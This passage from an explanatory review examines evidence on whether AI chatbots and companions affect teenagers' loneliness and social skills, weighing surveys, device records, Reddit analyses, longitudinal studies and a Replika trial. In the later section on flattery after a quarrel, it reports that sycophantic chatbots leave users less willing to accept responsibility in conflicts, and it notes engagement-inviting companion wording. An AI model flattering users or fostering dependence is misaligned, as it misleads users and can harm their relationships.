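| NPR, on the Jed Foundation's survey | US students, 9 to 17 | Any chatbot, ever | 90% |
| Common Sense Media | US, 13 to 17 | A companion, broadly defined, ever | 72% |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | US, 13 to 17 | AI in free time, at least weekly | 47% |
| Engadget, on Pew's survey | US, 13 to 17 | Any chatbot, daily | Nearly a third |
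| Contemporary Pediatrics, on Aura's records | US, 4 to 17 | A generative AI app on the child's device | Nearly a third |
| University of Bath | Students at one English university | Mental health support, past six months | 1 in 4 |
| RAND | US, 12 to 21 | Mental health advice | Nearly 1 in 5 |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | England, mostly 11 to 18 | Mental health support, past year | 2.7% |

Different question wording explains part of the gap between the last two rows. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, RAND's researchers asked about "advice or help when you feel sad, angry, or nervous." A teenager might say yes to that after asking ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam. The English survey instead listed AI among the places where students might have got mental health support, alongside websites and specialist services. Okechukwu and colleagues thought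 this had probably lowered their estimate, since a student who had vented to a chatbot might not count that as support.

The 2.7% figure may also depend on when the English students answered, which was between February and May 2025. In two American surveys that Okechukwu and colleagues cite, the share using chatbots for mental health advice rose from 13.1% in February and March of that year to 19.2% in November. The English schools were mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool and joined by invitation, so 2.7% is not a national estimate.

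Of the 662 students in the English study who had used AI for mental health support, 92.1% had also used some other source in the past year, and nearly half had used formal services. This suggests that few had given up human help entirely, at least in early 2025. It doesn't rule out that some turned to people less often. A boy who saw the school counselor in March and told a chatbot about a quarrel in April would count as using both, even if he would once have taken the quarrel to a friend.

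American teenagers may be hiding such conversations. In RAND's survey, 63% of those who used chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026). Teenagers who keep this private can still have full social lives, but their parents and friends can't judge how much they confide in a chatbot.

Estimates of time spent differ even more than estimates of use. Users in the Aura records spent a mean of 2.37 minutes a day on generative AI apps. The median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds, while the heaviest users spent more than 40 minutes. The October census figure was about an hour, but it covered only those who had used AI the day before. Including days without AI lowers the average, and young people often misremember their screen time.

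The Aura records cover only children whose parents chose to monitor them, and they miss what a child does on a school laptop. Of the AI users in Common Sense Media's March survey, 44% used AI on a school computer or tablet, so Aura's totals are probably too low. The skew in use matters most in Aura's figures, because if companions harm social skills by taking up time, the harm would have to fall on a small group of heavy users. A survey of about 1,000 teenagers may include too few of them to study.

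### What teenagers type and what they tell

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026), a second study of Aura families, examined what 3,363 children and teenagers typed into AI apps over nine months of 2025. A language model identified the themes in everything one person typed into one app on one day, and the researchers checked its results against their own coding. On 62% of these days, the young person used the app as a tool, for example to solve a math problem. Friend-like conversation appeared on 6%, romantic role-play on 8% and sexual role-play on 15%. A single day could have several themes.

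Role-play took up more words than tool use and was relatively more common among younger users, which complicates the usual picture of a companion as a sympathetic listener. Someone writing a romance with a fictional character may be looking for entertainment or trying out how to respond to affection. The researchers counted chatbot use as social practice only when the user sought help with a real interaction, but acknowledged that role-play might serve the same purpose. They also never saw the chatbots' replies, so the study can't show how often a chatbot flattered or disagreed with its user.

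The study excluded apps such as Snapchat, which have a built-in chatbot but are not mainly AI apps. Its records therefore omit teenagers' exchanges with a chatbot that appears among their friends' messages, and those exchanges could affect friendships differently from sessions with Character.AI.

Teenagers' own accounts give more detail about why they turn to chatbots. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told NPR that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his grades would survive. He said his friends did the same. Friends can offer that reassurance too, but they may get tired of the question or admit that they're just as frightened. His account alone isn't enough to tell whether using ChatGPT spared his friends some repetition or replaced a conversation in which they would have found out that they were all nervous.

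The largest collection of such accounts comes from Reddit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi of Drexel University, narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 communities to 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Users described comfort, recognition and a chance to rehearse relationships. They also described emotional dependence, disruption to school and social life, and using the companion in place of people. They felt guilt or grief over the companion even though they knew it was artificial.

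That last finding bears on the worry about wrong expectations. The Reddit posts suggest that users can feel obligations toward a chatbot even when they know it isn't a person, so the common reassurance that teenagers know the difference and will act accordingly may not hold. The posts don't show whether those feelings change how users treat their friends.

The study shows that both rehearsal and substitution happen, but not how often, because its sample overrepresents problems by design. The Drexel researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, then told a language model to prioritize passages about dependence, loneliness and the replacement of human support. Someone who chats with a companion twice a month without concern also has little reason to post.

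The researchers also did not know who wrote each post, so they had the same language model guess whether the author was 13 to 17, using clues such as a stated age or a mention of parents and teachers. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. The missed posts may have come from teenagers who wrote less about school and family.

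### Which came first

The link between AI use and loneliness could appear even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely. Half of the lonely teenagers use a chatbot every day because they have nobody to talk to, and a quarter of the other 800 do so for other reasons. Of the 300 daily users, 100 are lonely (33%), compared with 100 of the remaining 700 teenagers (14%). A survey would therefore find daily users more than twice as likely to be lonely.

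The March survey contains a likely example of reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. Of the AI users who found it very or pretty hard to make friends, 47% had practiced conversations or social skills with AI, compared with 37% of those who didn't find it hard at all. It is at least as plausible that difficulty making friends led these users to practice with AI as that the practice made friendship harder.

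Something else could also cause both loneliness and AI use. A teenager who has just moved to a new town may be lonely and have more time for chatbots, and both may pass once she makes friends. Common Sense Media acknowledges each of these possibilities. It plans to repeat the survey with new groups of young people, which will show whether loneliness and AI use rise together across the country, but not whether a particular teenager became lonelier after starting to use a companion.

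Chatbot use may also be both a cause and a result of teenagers' loneliness. Maheux, whose group has studied middle schoolers, told NPR that preliminary data suggest young people with worse mental health seek out AI and that using it may then make their problems worse.

Measuring loneliness, however accurately, doesn't show whether chatbots affect social skills. The most relevant survey questions are whether teenagers have used skills they practiced with chatbots in real life and whether they find it hard to make friends, but both rely on teenagers' judgments of themselves. A boy who talks over everyone may think he converses well, and a girl with good friends may find making new ones agonizing. None of these surveys of chatbot use included observations of teenagers with their friends or reports from those friends, as the Virginia research did.

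## What experiments and follow-up studies show

Most experiments and follow-up studies of AI companions have recruited adults and measured loneliness or well-being, so they offer only indirect evidence about teenagers' social skills. Two results come closest to supporting the claim that AI companions erode those skills, though neither shows that anyone lost a skill. In one, people who consulted a flattering chatbot became less willing to accept responsibility in a quarrel. In the other, Chinese college students who felt supported by chatbots tended to report more anxiety about dealing with people a couple of months later.

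Experiments and follow-up studies can show more about cause and effect than a single survey can. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to chatbots, so the chatbot probably caused any difference that appears afterward. Follow-up studies can show whether chatbot use or a change in friendships came first, but they can't rule out a third factor that affects both.

### Which chatbot young adolescents prefer

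In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two short conversations to 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. In both, a student complained to a chatbot that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. One chatbot talked like a friend, with lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens." The other was kind but pointed out that AI has no feelings, and described what many students experience. The researchers randomized the order of the conversations and kept their length and advice similar.

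Most adolescents (66.8%) and parents (53.4%) preferred the friend-like chatbot, while 13.8% of adolescents and 28.8% of parents preferred the more transparent one. The rest liked both equally. The adolescents' percentages leave out 31 participants, 27 of whom didn't want to chat with either. Counting all 31, about 60% of adolescents chose the friend-like chatbot.

| Adolescents' average rating, from 1 to 5 | Friend-like chatbot | Transparent chatbot |
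|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and her co-authors describe the two chatbots as similarly helpful because the difference in helpfulness ratings was not statistically significant. But that difference was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant. Adolescents may well have found the friend-like chatbot more helpful as well as warmer.

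Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot also had somewhat weaker relationships. Their parents rated their family relationships at 46.6 on average, compared with 51.9 for adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot, on a scale where 50 is typical and 10 points is one standard deviation. They also reported more stress and anxiety, though their parents did not report significantly more depression. Kim and colleagues call these adolescents socially and emotionally vulnerable, but as a group they scored close to the national average on most of these measures. These findings are also correlational, because the researchers could randomize only the conversations.

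The adolescents' preference for a chatbot doesn't show that it would harm them. None of them chatted with one in the study, and the survey took only about 15 minutes. Many children would also prefer a warm teacher to a formal one, but that wouldn't mean the warm teacher was bad for them. Both conversations end with the student planning to speak to the group, so even the friend-like chatbot directs its user back to other people. Critics would worry more about its earlier line, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime," which gives a hurt child a reason to return to the chatbot.

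The experiment does show that a developer can make a chatbot seem closer and more human to a 12-year-old just by changing its wording. Artificial characters can also change what adolescents do, at least briefly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which adolescents took more risks after an avatar encouraged risk-taking and fewer after an avatar discouraged it. This fits the argument that a companion's design matters more than its mere presence.

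### Following students over time

Nagata and her co-authors call longitudinal evidence on adolescents "especially limited." Their main example is *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), which studied Chinese adolescents' dependence on AI and their mental health. It used a cross-lagged panel model, which estimates whether earlier dependence predicts later mental health, and whether earlier mental health predicts later dependence, after allowing for how stable each one is.

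According to Nagata and colleagues, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. Distressed adolescents became more dependent partly because they used AI to escape their feelings or to find social connection. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, lists entertainment and practical help among the other motives tested.

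We would expect this order if chatbots mostly attract teenagers who are already struggling. But the study is weak evidence about today's companions, because the journal received the paper in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and both the technology and teenagers' use of it have changed a great deal since. The study also measured mental health, not social skill.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026), a newer study, comes closer to examining social skills. It surveyed students at four colleges in the Chinese provinces of Jiangxi and Guangdong three times, about eight weeks apart, and analyzed responses from the 1,200 who answered every time. The surveys measured how supported students felt by AI chatbots, how lonely they were, and their social interaction anxiety, which is fear and discomfort when dealing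 with people.

Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey tended to be less lonely at the third, after Hu controlled for earlier loneliness. But feeling supported by chatbots also predicted more social interaction anxiety at the next survey, which in turn predicted more loneliness. A researcher who measured only loneliness could have missed the anxiety and concluded that the chatbots were helping.

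The retreat cycle predicts rising anxiety, whereas one would hope to see anxiety fall if the students were using chatbots to rehearse. But anxiety is not a lack of skill. Hu did not measure how often students saw other people or what practice they got, and warns against concluding that AI had replaced anyone. An event during the term, such as falling out with a roommate, could have both sent a student to a chatbot for support and made her more nervous around people. Students in the same class also resemble each other, so the results may be less certain than the usual statistical tests suggest. Hu could not correct for this because the data did not show who was in which class.

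Hu also found that chatbot support was associated with lower later loneliness mainly among students who already felt well supported by family and friends. Among those who felt poorly supported, the link was not significant. This weakens the argument that companions are a lifeline for isolated young people, although a chatbot could still help such students in ways a loneliness questionnaire doesn't measure.

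### Adults over a year

The largest of the adult follow-up studies, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (*Psychological Science*, 2026), tracked more than 2,000 people in four Western countries for 12 months. The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness.

When researchers measured emotional isolation with a single question, people whose social use of chatbots increased tended to become lonelier. That effect was not significant when they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The researchers think loneliness may drive people to chatbots, which may then deepen it, but they describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. The headline of the news report by Hedrih (2026), *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness,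 study finds*, mentions only the possibility that chatbots deepen loneliness.

A single question gives a noisy answer, since a bad weekend can make someone feel isolated on the day of the survey. A broad measure may be too stable to show a real change in how alone someone feels at night. An effect that appears on one reasonable measure but not another is not yet well established, even in adults.

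For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, all 18 or over, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person (β between −0.14 and −0.17), and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The researchers conclude that heavier users had lower well-being mainly because they had less contact with people.

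That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The team asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so nobody can tell whether it had fallen. On this point, the year-long study is no better than a single survey. People with few friends may have had few all along and liked Character.AI for that reason.

The estimates also fit the explanation poorly. The part of the link between engagement and well-being that ran through in-person contact was about −0.02, or a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The rest was −0.05 or −0.06, more than twice as large, but the researchers set it aside because it was not statistically significant. If the estimates are taken at face value, in-person contact accounts for about a quarter of a small association.

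Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the platform through which the researchers recruited them. The heaviest Character.AI users and the happiest participants were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but no adjustment can show how the people who left fared afterward. The study makes chatbots look worse than they are if many of those people were heavy users who were doing fine, and better than they are if those users' lives had got worse.

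The study is more informative about how use changes. About a quarter of the returning participants had stopped using Character.AI within the year. Among the 331 who still used it, the number who described their chatbots partly in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Intensive use at the first survey predicted more companionship later (β = 0.32), even after the researchers controlled for how much people already used chatbots for company. Some users evidently develop a relationship they didn't set out to have. If teenagers do the same, asking them why they first opened an app will reveal little about their relationship with it now.

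### A randomized trial of a companion

The best way to find out whether AI companions affect people's relationships is to randomly assign some people to use one and others to do something else. Guingrich and Graziano, of Princeton University, did this with 183 people in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). One group chatted with Replika for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days, and the other played word games for the same time. Participants completed four surveys during the study and gave interviews on the first and last days.

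*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial that compared chatting with Replika to playing word games. Chatting with Replika had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone who tries a companion gets hooked.

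But the trial required only 10 minutes of chatting a day, or three and a half hours in total, which some heavy users would reach in a weekend. It was also small. If each group had about half of the participants, a simple comparison of their final scores would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 of a standard deviation. It would probably have missed one as small as the 0.10 that separated Australians with and without good early friendships. Repeating the surveys makes small effects somewhat easier to detect, but the trial could still have missed a modest one.

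Both groups spent 10 minutes a day, one talking with a companion and the other playing word games, so the trial is a poor test of whether companions do harm by displacing other activities. It is a better test of whether conversation with a companion affects people in ways a solitary pastime does not, and it found no sign of this over three weeks.

Participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like said it had a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends. People with a stronger desire for social connection were more likely to see it that way, but lonelier people were not. Guingrich and Graziano assigned the chatbot at random but could not control how human it seemed to each participant, so those who noticed an impact may have been people who took the exercise more seriously. A greater impact is also not necessarily a harmful one.

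Even so, the result suggests why the preferences of the American 11- to 15-year-olds could matter. Friend-like wording made a chatbot seem more human to them, and people in the Replika trial who found the chatbot more human thought it affected their relationships more. If both links hold for teenagers, a chatbot's tone could influence how it affects their friendships. So far, the evidence for each link comes from a separate study with different participants.

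### Flattery after a quarrel

The experiments most relevant to the argument about friction concern sycophancy. Nagata and colleagues report that a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to accept responsibility in conflicts with others. Quarrels often end when someone accepts some responsibility, so willingness to accept it is closer to social skill than any measure of loneliness is.

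The effect also doesn't depend on hours of use or an emotional bond. A boy who has never thought of ChatGPT as a companion might forget his friend's birthday, ask ChatGPT whether the friend is overreacting, be told that his own feelings are completely valid, and decide not to apologize.

Experiments based on one conversation can't show whether people learn anything lasting from it. Maladaptive relational learning is supposed to be a change in what a person expects from others in general, while the experiments found a change in how people saw a conflict. Teenagers have always had loyal friends who take their side, which may have the same effect. But after hearing about three such quarrels in a month, a friend may start to ask whether the teenager is causing them, which a sycophantic chatbot is unlikely to do.

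Willingness to apologize is also an imperfect predictor of behavior, since people may feel less guilty after such a conversation but still apologize to keep the friend.

### From adults to teenagers

AI companions may affect teenagers more than adults. A 35-year-old who spends a year talking mainly to Replika may get worse at settling arguments, but a 13-year-old may not yet have learned how to settle them. Younger users may also be more trusting. Among the 11- to 15-year-olds who read the two conversations, the younger ones trusted the friend-like chatbot slightly more (r = −0.15 between age and trust).

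In UNC's *Ask a Professor* (2025), Maheux says she considers 10- to 14-year-olds the most vulnerable to digital risks in general. She says they are independent enough to find things online that their parents would rather they didn't, but most can't yet cope with everything they find. This is an expert's reading of the research rather than a result from a trial of AI companions.

School makes it harder for a chatbot to replace contact with other people. A teenager who would rather talk only to a chatbot still has to sit next to classmates, work on projects with them and eat lunch around them, while an adult who lives alone and works from home can avoid almost everyone. If losing contact with people is the main danger, some adults may be more exposed to it than most teenagers, at least during term.

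The line between adolescents and adults also depends on the definition. The median age of the Character.AI users who returned for the second survey was 26, so up to half of them would count as adolescents by the APA's definition. But all were at least 18 and had already been through the school years when, according to the developmental argument, people learn most about getting along with friends. They had also all used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters before joining the study, so they may resemble committed teenage users more than typical adults.

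### Studies under way

Maheux's team was launching a longitudinal study in September 2025 to examine how digital risks affect different children over time. The pilot data measured only how many children used generative AI on their own mobile devices, which was 20% of those aged 10 to 12 and 42% of those aged 13 and 14. Maheux told UNC that she and her colleagues "suspect" that children who turn to a chatbot for friendship or romance because they are lonely at school will fare worse than those who use one to learn. Following the same children could show whether the lonely children do fare worse, and whether they were already faring worse when they started using chatbots.

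Ha's planned study of 300 adolescents and their romantic partners, funded by the National Institute of Mental Health, will examine relationships more directly. According to Arizona State University, it will follow them for 18 months, six months longer than either of the adult studies. The participants will share data from their phones, so the researchers won't have to rely on teenagers' memories of when and how much they talked to a chatbot. If the records are detailed enough, they could show whether a teenager turned to a chatbot before or after a relationship began to go wrong.

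The researchers plan to examine how digital interactions affect the couples' relationships, mental health and schoolwork. Relationship quality is an imperfect measure of social skills, because an easygoing partner can make up for a teenager's weak ones. But because the study includes both partners, the team could compare their accounts of an argument. The main drawback is that every participant will have a romantic partner at the start, so the study will include few of the isolated teenagers whom clinicians worry about most.
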